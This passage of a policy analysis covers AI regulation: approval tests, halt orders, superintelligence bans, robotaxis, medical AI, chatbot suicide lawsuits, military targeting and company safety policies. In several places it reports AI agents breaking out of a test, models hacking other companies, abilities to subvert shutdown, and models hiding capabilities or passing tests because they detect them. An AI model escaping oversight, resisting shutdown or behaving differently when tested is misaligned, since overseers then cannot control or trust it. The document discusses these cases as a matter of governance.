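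Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a mandatory permit system with no plausible basis in statute. But when a company agrees to a request, as OpenAI did, courts have no order to review. An approval law would at least produce a formal decision, and Congress could require the government to publish its reasons and let the developer appeal.

Such a law would do less to address another complaint, that review slows innovation and favours established firms. ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) warns that even voluntary review could turn into gatekeeping with these effects. Big companies can pay for lawyers and evaluators, and wait months for a decision, more easily than a newcomer can. A law that applied only to frontier models would limit the damage, because anyone able to train one already has a great deal of money.

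### What to do with an unreliable test

An approval system can only work as well as its test distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones. Suppose 1 model in 100 is dangerous, and a test catches 80% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. Out of 10,000 models, the test would catch 80 dangerous ones, miss 20, and wrongly flag 495 safe ones.

| Result | Dangerous | Safe | Share that are dangerous |
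|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 13.9% |
| Cleared | 20 | 9,405 | 0.2% |

About six out of seven flagged models are safe, because safe models are so much more common to begin with. A developer whose model the regulator had blocked could truthfully say that it was probably harmless. That would not make the regulator wrong. Suppose that holding a model back gives the developer time to find and remove any fault. The regulator should then hold it back when

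*p* × *M* > *D*,

where *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, *M* is the cost of releasing a dangerous one and *D* is the cost of the delay. If the delay costs £1 billion in lost benefits, the right decision changes with the size of the possible disaster.

| Cost of a miss | Expected loss from releasing a flagged model | Expected loss from releasing a cleared model | Better decision |
|---|---|---|---|
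| £5 billion | £0.7 billion | £0.01 billion | Release both |
| £100 billion | £13.9 billion | £0.2 billion | Hold the flagged model, release the cleared one |
| £1 trillion | £139 billion | £2.1 billion | Hold both |

So the regulator should follow the test only when a miss costs between about 7 and 470 times as much as a delay. Below that range, it should release even flagged models, and above it, the test is too weak to justify releasing even models that pass. If the test caught 99% of dangerous models, the expected loss from releasing a cleared model in the £1 trillion case would fall to about £0.1 billion, and release would be the better choice. Spending money on improving the test could therefore benefit developers as much as the public.

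A regulator could also test flagged models again. If a second test were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first test's, 72% of the models flagged by both would be dangerous. This is a good reason to treat a first flag as grounds for a short delay rather than a final refusal. But a dangerous model that can detect when it is being tested may well pass both tests.

Nobody knows whether the share of dangerous models is 1 in 100. If it were 1 in 10, about 64% of flagged models and 2.3% of cleared ones would be dangerous, so the regulator's assumption about the share matters as much as the test. Regulators, like developers, have lopsided incentives, because they get blamed for a disaster but seldom for delaying a useful model.

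### Orders to pause or withdraw

An emergency power lets an authority act on what it learns after a model is running. Lieu's bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary a similar power. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs describes it as a "targeted" authority for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

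Anthropic has circulated a draft bill with a more specific test. The government could halt a model only if it risked causing at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the Commerce Department would in effect be the only agency able to do it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. A numerical threshold gives companies some certainty, but officials would have to forecast the deaths. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which killed nobody, might not meet the threshold even if it showed that something much worse was possible.

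A halt order also depends on someone noticing the danger. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had broken out, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. No official could have ordered a stop during that time. A halt order works best against a model on its developer's servers, since it can only stop further distribution of an open-weight model.

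Shutting down a model can itself be dangerous once people rely on it. If several hospitals used the same model to prioritise emergency patients, switching it off without notice could kill someone. The authority would need to be able to order a return to an earlier version, or cut off only the dangerous function. It would also need to act before a court had heard both sides, when the risk of abuse is greatest. To limit that risk, an order could take effect at once but lapse after a few weeks unless a judge confirmed it.

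### Limits on the speed of development

Approval and halt orders apply to one model at a time. The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI, the federal testing centre, set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing frontier models, and require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors without people. The aim would be to keep capabilities from improving faster than anyone can test them.

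An AI system's abilities are hard to cap because they are hard to measure, as METR found with Mythos 5, and a developer close to the cap would have little reason to help the testers. Computing power is much easier to measure, but better algorithms weaken a limit on it. If a rule let a company use 50% more computing power each year, and better algorithms tripled what each unit could achieve each year, the company's effective computing power would grow four and a half times a year.

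In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders' staff drafted a bill that would limit a different input by stopping the construction of new AI data centres (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). Construction sites would be easy for inspectors to find. But existing data centres would keep running, and developers could keep using them to improve their algorithms. The bill would also hold back harmless uses of AI that need the same data centres.

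A rule requiring human oversight comes closest to addressing the concern, but companies could formally comply without providing real oversight. An engineer who approves 5,000 changes a day, for example, has not understood them. An inspector would have to check how long people spent on their reviews and how often they rejected something, as well as whether someone signed off.

The SAFE AI Act's timetable is a serious weakness. The emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months. If the length of tasks AI agents can manage kept doubling every seven months, it would grow about sixfold in that time.

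The Sanders–Casar bill would stop development of advanced AI until a new federal agency was working and had set rules for reviewing models. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment. If officials were slow, companies would have to wait under this bill, whereas the SAFE AI Act would leave them free to proceed. If Congress refused to fund the agency, the supposedly temporary pause might never end.

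### What counts as superintelligence

The Sanders–Casar bill would make superintelligence permanently illegal. Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the state dissolves them. With penalties like these, people need to know exactly what is forbidden, but the sponsors have described it in different ways.

In their undated summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. They also include any system able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". In their 3 September announcement, they instead referred to systems that "surpass human intelligence", and added those with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown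 commands. Reporting on the bill three weeks later, Cappelletti also left out "match" and used "exceeds".

Whether a ban covers AI that matches human performance or only AI that exceeds it could decide whether a product already on sale is legal. OpenAI released Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI about as capable as a person across most mental work, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If Brockman is right, Astra would fall under the broader ban but perhaps not the narrower one.

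The scope of a ban on AI systems that outperform humans also depends on which humans the law uses for comparison. Leading models already outperform a typical adult at many tasks, including programming, translation and answering scientific questions, so a ban using that standard would cover models that millions of people use. If a system has to outperform the best specialist in nearly every field, a developer could defend itself by finding a few fields in which its model still fell short, and the ban might not apply to any system until a dangerous one existed.

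Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) makes the first of these objections. The bill also forbids systems with certain "precursor" traits, and Reason argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has them. The sponsors did justify the bill by citing models that had escaped control and hacked other companies, and the bill would forbid much the same abilities.

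Supporters could answer that this effect is intended, since they want to stop companies from building on models that already misbehave. According to the summary, the new agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, so a model with one of them would not necessarily have to be destroyed. These are good arguments for a regulatory order but weaker ones for a prison sentence. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, and engineers often cannot predict what a model will be able to do after training.

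The test of disempowering humanity has the opposite fault. Nobody can run a trial in which a model overthrows a government, so a developer could honestly say that no evaluation had shown its model could do this, and the only conclusive evidence would come too late to use.

British legislators face the same problem. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has proposed an Artificial Superintelligence Bill, but a law on superintelligence can work only if a court can recognise which systems it covers. The Joint Committee on Human Rights put more weight on control, recommending a ban that would include systems able to evade it. The danger depends more on control than on intelligence, because a brilliant system that people can reliably switch off is much less of a threat than a mediocre one that they cannot. But during tests, a model might hide its ability to evade control.

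It may be easier to forbid an activity than a level of ability. Reason reports that in November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Inspectors could look for that in a company's work records without judging how intelligent the resulting AI was. They would still have to decide how much AI involvement to allow, because AI already does part of the research at leading developers, and even a model that finds an error in an engineer's code has contributed a little to its successor.

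### Acting before anyone has proved the danger

The main argument for letting regulators stop an AI system without proof that it is dangerous is that some mistakes cannot be undone. A regulator that wrongly blocks a safe model can approve it the next year, but it cannot undo the mistake of approving a dangerous one after thousands of people have copied its weights or it has killed a million people. A rule that required complete proof of extinction risk would never let a regulator act in time, because only extinction itself would provide that proof.

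Delay can also do irreversible harm, because patients may die while a regulator holds back a model that would have helped to find a treatment. This is a strong objection to long delays for models with modest risks, and the calculation above accounts for it by counting the lost benefits. It is much less persuasive against delaying a system that might kill most of humanity, unless the chance of that is extremely small.

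Britain has previously restricted research without proof that it would injure anyone. In 1984 a committee of inquiry chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that scientists should not keep human embryos alive for research beyond 14 days after fertilisation. At about that point a band of cells called the primitive streak appears, and the embryo can no longer split into twins. People disagreed deeply about what an embryo was owed, but inspectors could easily check a limit set in days. Parliament made the limit law in 1990 and created a licensing authority and criminal penalties.

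The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had embryology in mind when it called for an AI bill in 2023, but embryology is only a partial precedent. The 14-day rule settled a moral disagreement and did not depend on a forecast. It also barely restricted research for decades, because until 2016 nobody had kept a human embryo alive in a laboratory for even 13 days. AI companies, by contrast, are spending enormous sums to build what a superintelligence ban would forbid, and they have no equivalent of a day count for measuring how close they are.

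The embryo law also shows how new technology can put an early definition in doubt. The 1990 Act described an embryo in terms of fertilisation, and cloning later made it possible to create one without fertilisation. When the High Court ruled in 2001 that the Act did not cover cloned embryos, Parliament passed an emergency ban on reproductive cloning within weeks. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided in 2003 that the original Act had covered them after all. Critics who call AI bans premature can fairly expect more such problems, since AI changes faster than embryology did. That is a reason to let the regulator update its definitions, subject to a vote in Parliament or Congress, but not necessarily a reason to delay the bans.

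Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, has wanted an AI agency since at least 2023 and accepts that a temporary pause may be needed, perhaps for years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) he opposes the bill because its ban would be permanent and unilateral. A ban with a condition for ending it would address his objection to permanence. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, have called for a prohibition that would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence can be built safely, along with strong public support. But experts disagree so much about the risk that they might never reach a consensus, so this prohibition could in practice be nearly as strict as a permanent one.

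Other critics say a ban would be unenforceable because developers abroad might ignore it and domestic developers might train models in secret. At present, frontier training would be hard to hide because it requires a large data centre and many skilled staff, any of whom could report it. Enforcement would get harder as better algorithms let smaller groups do the same work with fewer chips. Even if a ban worked only while frontier training was hard to hide, it could give researchers several more years to work on safety.

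A badly written ban could hinder that research. To learn how a model resists being shut down, researchers need a model that can resist, and a law against such systems might outlaw experiments as well as products. Studying only older, weaker models would leave researchers unsure how newer ones behave. Warnock's committee faced a similar conflict and recommended allowing research before the 14-day limit, but only under licence. An AI law could likewise license dangerous experiments on isolated computers, with officials present. It would also need to bar commercial use of the model, because otherwise developers would have a reason to label their products as safety research.

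## Laws for AI that already affects whether people live or die

Officials licensed driverless cars and cleared AI for use in surgery long before anyone drafted a ban on superintelligence. Injuries and deaths have since followed the use of AI on roads, in hospitals, in chatbot conversations and in war, so there is now a record to judge the rules by.

### Driverless cars

In California, a company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test cars with nobody at the wheel, and another to offer them to the public. Under federal law, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet safety standards, and the government does not approve cars before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can demand a recall if a defect appears later. Since 2021 it has also required companies to report crashes involving automated driving.

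On 18 May 2026, robotaxis run by Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, drove into active construction zones. Restrictions followed, and in June Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars, which for robotaxis mostly means updating their software. The problem returned in November, when three Waymos entered a closed stretch of Highway 101 and another seemed to try to get past police cars that were holding back traffic, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026).

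On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order covers both the testing and the public permit and lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the fault. Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incidents had involved no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The DMV deserves credit for acting before a car hit a road worker. In response to the order, Waymo stopped freeway rides in every city where it offered them, including those outside California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

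The DMV could act early because the near misses happened in public, where police and other drivers saw them, and because it could restrict a permit without first winning a court case. Nobody outside OpenAI could watch its agents leave their test in July.

Waymo can fairly reply that its cars are safer than human drivers. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Waymo divides its crashes by its mileage and compares the result with a human rate drawn from police records, adjusted for the streets its cars use and for minor crashes that people never report. Outsiders can check Waymo's crashes because it has to report them to the federal government, but Waymo chose the adjustments to the human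 rate.

The figures are much less informative about deaths. Roughly 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so average human driving over the distance these figures cover would produce about three deaths. Chance alone could easily make that one or five. The overall average is also little help in judging safety on freeways, where Waymo began carrying the public only in late 2025, and no help in judging safety in construction zones. A fleet that is safer than human drivers in general can still endanger road workers. But if the ban lasts, some passengers will travel with human drivers instead, so the DMV would need separate freeway figures to know whether its order prevents more injuries than it causes.

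### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to authorise most AI medical devices before anyone can sell them, but it seldom requires a trial on patients. About 96% of the 1,247 devices on one version of its list came through a route called 510(k), according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. This route requires the manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, but the older device may contain no AI.

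*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices a total of 182 times. Of these recalls, 109 concerned errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the proportion for all 510(k) devices. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, after adjustment for the type of manufacturer, the medical specialty and the year of clearance.

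That is decent evidence for requiring more tests before sale, though companies that skip clinical testing may be careless in other ways. It is not evidence that most AI devices are dangerous, since 94% were not recalled, though some of those may have faults that nobody has noticed.

The case of TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, shows how hard it can be to establish whether AI has hurt anyone. The system shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* found that in about three years on the market without AI, the device drew seven unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. After the manufacturer added AI in 2021, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least 10 people were injured. Two patients who had strokes are suing. The device's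 current owner says there is no credible evidence that the AI caused any injury.

Surgeons may have used the device more often after 2021 or reported problems more readily, so the increase is weaker evidence against the device than it looks. The reports do not include the number of operations, and a hundred reports from 2,000 operations would be far more alarming than a hundred from 200,000. They also leave out most of what an investigator would want to know about the AI. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, a study of the FDA's database, found that much of the information was missing or vague, and that there was nothing about whether the data used to train a device resembled the patients it was used on.

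Enforcement also takes people, so patients can lose some of a law's protection without Congress changing it. Reuters reports that the FDA unit that specialised in testing AI devices lost about 15 of its 40 scientists in early 2025, and that some reviewers' workloads have nearly doubled. The government says it applies the same rigorous standards as before.

British law sorts medical devices by risk. *Call for Evidence* (2025), from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), explains that manufacturers of low-risk devices can declare their own compliance, while independent "approved bodies" assess the rest. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had to report serious incidents within 15 days instead of 30, according to MHRA's *First major overhaul of medical device regulation comes into force* (2025). They must also report any significant increase in incidents too minor to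 report individually. California's frontier AI law has no such duty, so a run of harmless but revealing misbehaviour by AI agents can go unreported there.

Few people who know the British system seem content with it. In a call for evidence that drew 761 responses, 73% disagreed that the present rules were sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). People who answer such calls are more likely than others to want change, but the commission that ran this one agreed with them. In September 2026 it recommended that new AI models start under close supervision and gain fuller authorisation by performing well on real patients. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) adds that monitoring would continue for as long as a device was in use. The government has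 not yet formally responded.

These rules mostly don't cover general chatbots, the AI that patients consult most freely. In Britain, software counts as a medical device only if it has a medical purpose, and the makers of general chatbots do not market them for diagnosis. Yet nearly one person in ten uses a chatbot as their main source of health information, according to a survey that the MHRA cites. In the United States, The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) reports that none of the 1,614 AI devices on the FDA's list by September 2026 used generative AI, the kind behind chatbots.

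### Europe's high-risk tier

The EU's AI Act goes furthest in regulating AI by use. Besides its rules for general-purpose models, it has a "high-risk" tier that covers AI used as a safety component in products EU law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices, and AI with certain listed uses, including controlling critical infrastructure and sorting emergency calls. Developers of these systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable training data, keep logs, make human oversight possible and show that the system is accurate and robust. National authorities enforce these duties. Cars are largely exempt because the EU regulates vehicles under separate laws.

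These duties have not yet protected anybody, because they have not started. Those for listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026) records that an amending law postponing them took effect on 27 July. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 16 months late, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, a year late.

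Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the rules were delayed because the technical standards were not ready. A duty to be "accurate" means little to an engineer until somebody specifies how accurate and by what test, so a law in force without standards might have produced paperwork but little safety. In the meantime, Europe's older device rules still apply to medical devices. The delay matters more for products such as software that ranks emergency calls, which may have no comparable rules.

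### Chatbots and suicide

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother sued that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, also died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in August. No American state had a law in force at the time on how a companion chatbot should respond to a suicidal user. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026.

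California's law requires companies to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, including referral to a crisis service. At least every three hours, companies must also remind users they know to be children that they are talking to a machine. Anyone injured by a violation can sue. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many referrals they have made, but they need not report what happened to those users.

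The lawsuits seem to have changed companies' behavior sooner than legislation did. OpenAI introduced parental controls within weeks of the Raine family's suit, and Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations in November 2025. The companies may also have been anticipating the new laws or reacting to bad publicity, but it is hard to believe the suits had no effect.

They have been less dependable at providing compensation. Character.AI, once worth more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. A buyer has since bid just over $32 million for the platform, according to the company. Anyone with an unpaid claim would normally have to compete with other creditors for the proceeds. This is a small example of the weakness of liability, which is that a company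 may be unable to pay the people it has harmed.

Public authorities are now suing as well. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states, seven of them Republicans, sued OpenAI. Florida had sued in June, and there are dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect.

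The eight states rely on consumer protection law, as AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) explains. Under such laws a state can generally win by showing that a company misled the public about safety, without proving that a chatbot caused any particular death. This is a considerable advantage, because the evidence is weakest on causation. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users when OpenAI estimated how many were in crisis. At the world's average suicide rate, about 9 per 100,000 a year, some 72,000 people in a group that size would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. If the chatbot raised or lowered that rate by 1%, nobody could detect the difference of 720 deaths a year by counting users who had died.

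Chat logs can show that a chatbot discouraged someone from seeking help, but not what the person would have done otherwise. To learn whether a safety rule saves lives, researchers would have to compare similar users before and after a change in the chatbot, using data that only the companies hold.

### Military AI

The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The laws of war still apply, whatever the technology. They require commanders to distinguish civilians from combatants and take feasible precautions to verify a target. Each country's armed forces usually investigate their own compliance.

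On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American missiles struck a school in the town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children. Bloomberg reported that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, had recommended the site.

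AI's role in the strike is still disputed. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account of an unpublished Pentagon review, but the headline is misleading because the review blamed outdated imagery, flawed intelligence and staffing cuts as well as over-reliance on AI. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes that a human made the final decision. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time, and Anthropic's chief executive said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

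A human decision may have offered little protection in any case. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. If checking a target properly took an analyst two hours, keeping that pace would have taken 250 analysts working eight-hour shifts, and the Pentagon had been cutting staff. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that the American command responsible for the region has since tightened its procedures, partly by using more AI to verify intelligence. That might well catch an outdated photograph. But the public cannot judge the new procedures without knowing what the Pentagon found had gone wrong, and it had not released its findings by late November.

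International talks have produced no binding rules on autonomous weapons. Ninety-eight states supported a binding agreement at a conference in Geneva in November 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the conference works by consensus, and Russia rejected the word "negotiate", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose legal status is unsettled. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to American as well as Russian opposition.

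Even a successful treaty might not have covered the Minab strike, because the talks mainly concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, while Maven recommends targets to people. A rule that did cover it would have to set a minimum standard for checking an AI system's recommendations and require someone outside the chain of command to investigate when the check fails.

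### Frequent, countable and traceable harms

Regulators can learn more from past harm in some of these fields than in others. The last row of the table adds the disasters that worry legislators most.

| Danger | Frequency | Counting the harm | Tracing the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi crashes | Common | Crashes per mile | Car's own recordings |
| Faulty medical AI | Common | Incident reports, but no count of uses | Often disputed between device and surgeon |
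| Suicide after chatbot use | Common among hundreds of millions of users | Needs a comparison with similar people | Chat logs, but no proof of what would have happened otherwise |
| Mistaken military strikes | Common in war | Access to the site often restricted | Records mostly secret |
| Engineered pandemic or loss of control | No known case | No rate to measure | Possibly nobody left to investigate |

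Frequent injuries let a regulator notice when a product becomes more dangerous. If a product normally injures 100 people a month and a faulty update doubles the danger, the next month's total will be close to 200, far outside the usual variation, and the regulator can order a recall. But if a technology causes one disaster every ten years on average and its danger doubles, there is still a 41% chance that the next decade will bring one disaster or none, so the regulator could easily conclude that nothing had changed.

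When regulators can count injuries and trace them to a product, they can correct the rule as well as the product. If injuries fall after a regulator changes the permit conditions for robotaxis, the regulator has some reason to keep the change, and if they don't, it can try something else. Nobody can adjust a rule against engineered pandemics this way. Cyberattacks fall in between, since they are frequent but investigators often cannot tell whether the attackers used AI, let alone which model.

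Rules can still reduce a danger that has never caused harm, but they have to rely on its warning signs. The DMV acted without waiting for a death on Highway 101, because a car in a construction zone is plainly close to hitting somebody. An AI agent that escapes a test may be a similar warning, but nobody knows how close such an escape is to a catastrophe, and at present often only the company running the test sees it happen.

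## Company safety policies and public defences

Sometimes only the company running a test can see a warning sign, so no one else can respond immediately. Most leading developers have published policies on how they would respond to such signs, and some people would rather rely on these policies than on legislation. Others would put most of the effort into public defences, such as faster software patching and better disease surveillance.

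### How a company policy works

In a safety policy, a company names dangers, decides how capable a model would have to be to make each one serious, and promises protections for models that reach that threshold. The company then tests its models. If one has reached a threshold, the company adds the promised protections and then decides whether to release the model.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a biological or chemical weapon. For these models, the company promises programs that screen requests and answers, rewards for outsiders who find ways around these programs, and protection against theft of the models' weights. A higher threshold covers models that could replace the few hundred specialists who can design a new kind of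 weapon.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is also an employee, make the final decision and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals would create the risk anyway, the board and the trust must also approve the decision. No public authority has a vote, and the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

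### The Seoul commitments

At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to write policies of this kind, and four more joined later. They agreed to publish their thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise but said formal regulation would have to back it up, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

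The Midas Project (2025) found that by February 2025 most of the original 16 signatories, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had failed to keep at least one part of their Seoul promises. In November 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese companies, still had not published a safety policy. Publishing one was the easiest of the promises to keep, yet these eight were about nine months late, and nobody could penalise them.

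Existing policies leave companies a great deal of freedom. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. In many policies, companies said only that they "may consider" a step as serious as pausing development. Most had almost nothing on finding dangers that nobody had yet thought of.

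Low scores are partly to be expected in a young industry, and a company may do more than it promises in writing. But a company that copied the best practice among its rivals on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most developers could have tripled their scores by adopting existing practices.

### Weaker promises and more disclosure

Developers have since loosened some safety commitments and expanded others. In its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI said it might lower its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In September 2025, Google DeepMind broadened its policy to cover models that might manipulate people or resist being shut down.

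In May 2025, about a week before Anthropic first applied its security standard to a model, it removed the requirement to protect against sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the danger of weapons came mainly from many users getting round its filters, and that few employees could steal a model. That may be right, but a standard that a company can rewrite just before having to meet it does not bind the company as a law would.

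The biggest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the model would be safe. An executive said it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It argues that if one careful developer paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

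*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post defending the change, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay, asks whether the company had benefited from people who took the old promises at face value. The critic has the stronger argument. A promise to hold back matters most when rivals don't, because that is when holding back costs money, and the old pledge gave no protection then if the company could withdraw it.

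Anthropic now discloses more about the risks it takes but makes weaker promises to refuse them. It publishes a risk report every three to six months. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to demand an outside review of a report, and the reviewers have needed its approval. The company also promises not to use contracts to stop employees from raising safety concerns publicly. These measures help outsiders judge Anthropic's decisions but do not let anyone reverse them.

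### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's statement of 10 November 2026 was the first serious test of the new policy. The company's threshold for AI-accelerated progress is met if models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due largely to AI doing the research.

Doubling the pace of progress would more than double a year's gains. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better algorithms together normally make training nine times as effective in a year. At double the pace, two years of progress would fit into one, making training 81 times (9 × 9) as effective.

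In August, Anthropic reported that its pace had increased by a factor of less than two. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated that the figures in the unpublished version implied a factor of 1.97. Nobody can measure AI progress accurately enough to tell 1.97 from 2. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the mid-July models had not crossed the threshold.

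Zinner compared three versions of Anthropic's share prospectus. On 26 October the company warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it said the threshold had been met, but did not say which future models it was counting on, how much acceleration it expected from them or when.

Including expectations was sensible, since benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them. But a threshold based on a forecast is harder for outsiders to check, and METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom. The public learned of the decision from a filing that US securities law requires before a company sells shares publicly.

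Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to slow down. The company plans to record all its critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research, better tests of its models' aims, and reports on all this for outside reviewers. It promises to delay development only in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have a comparable model, which is unlikely while OpenAI and Google compete so closely with it. The second is when every rival that has such a model, or soon will, has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. If even one of those rivals lacks such measures, the second promise does not apply. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

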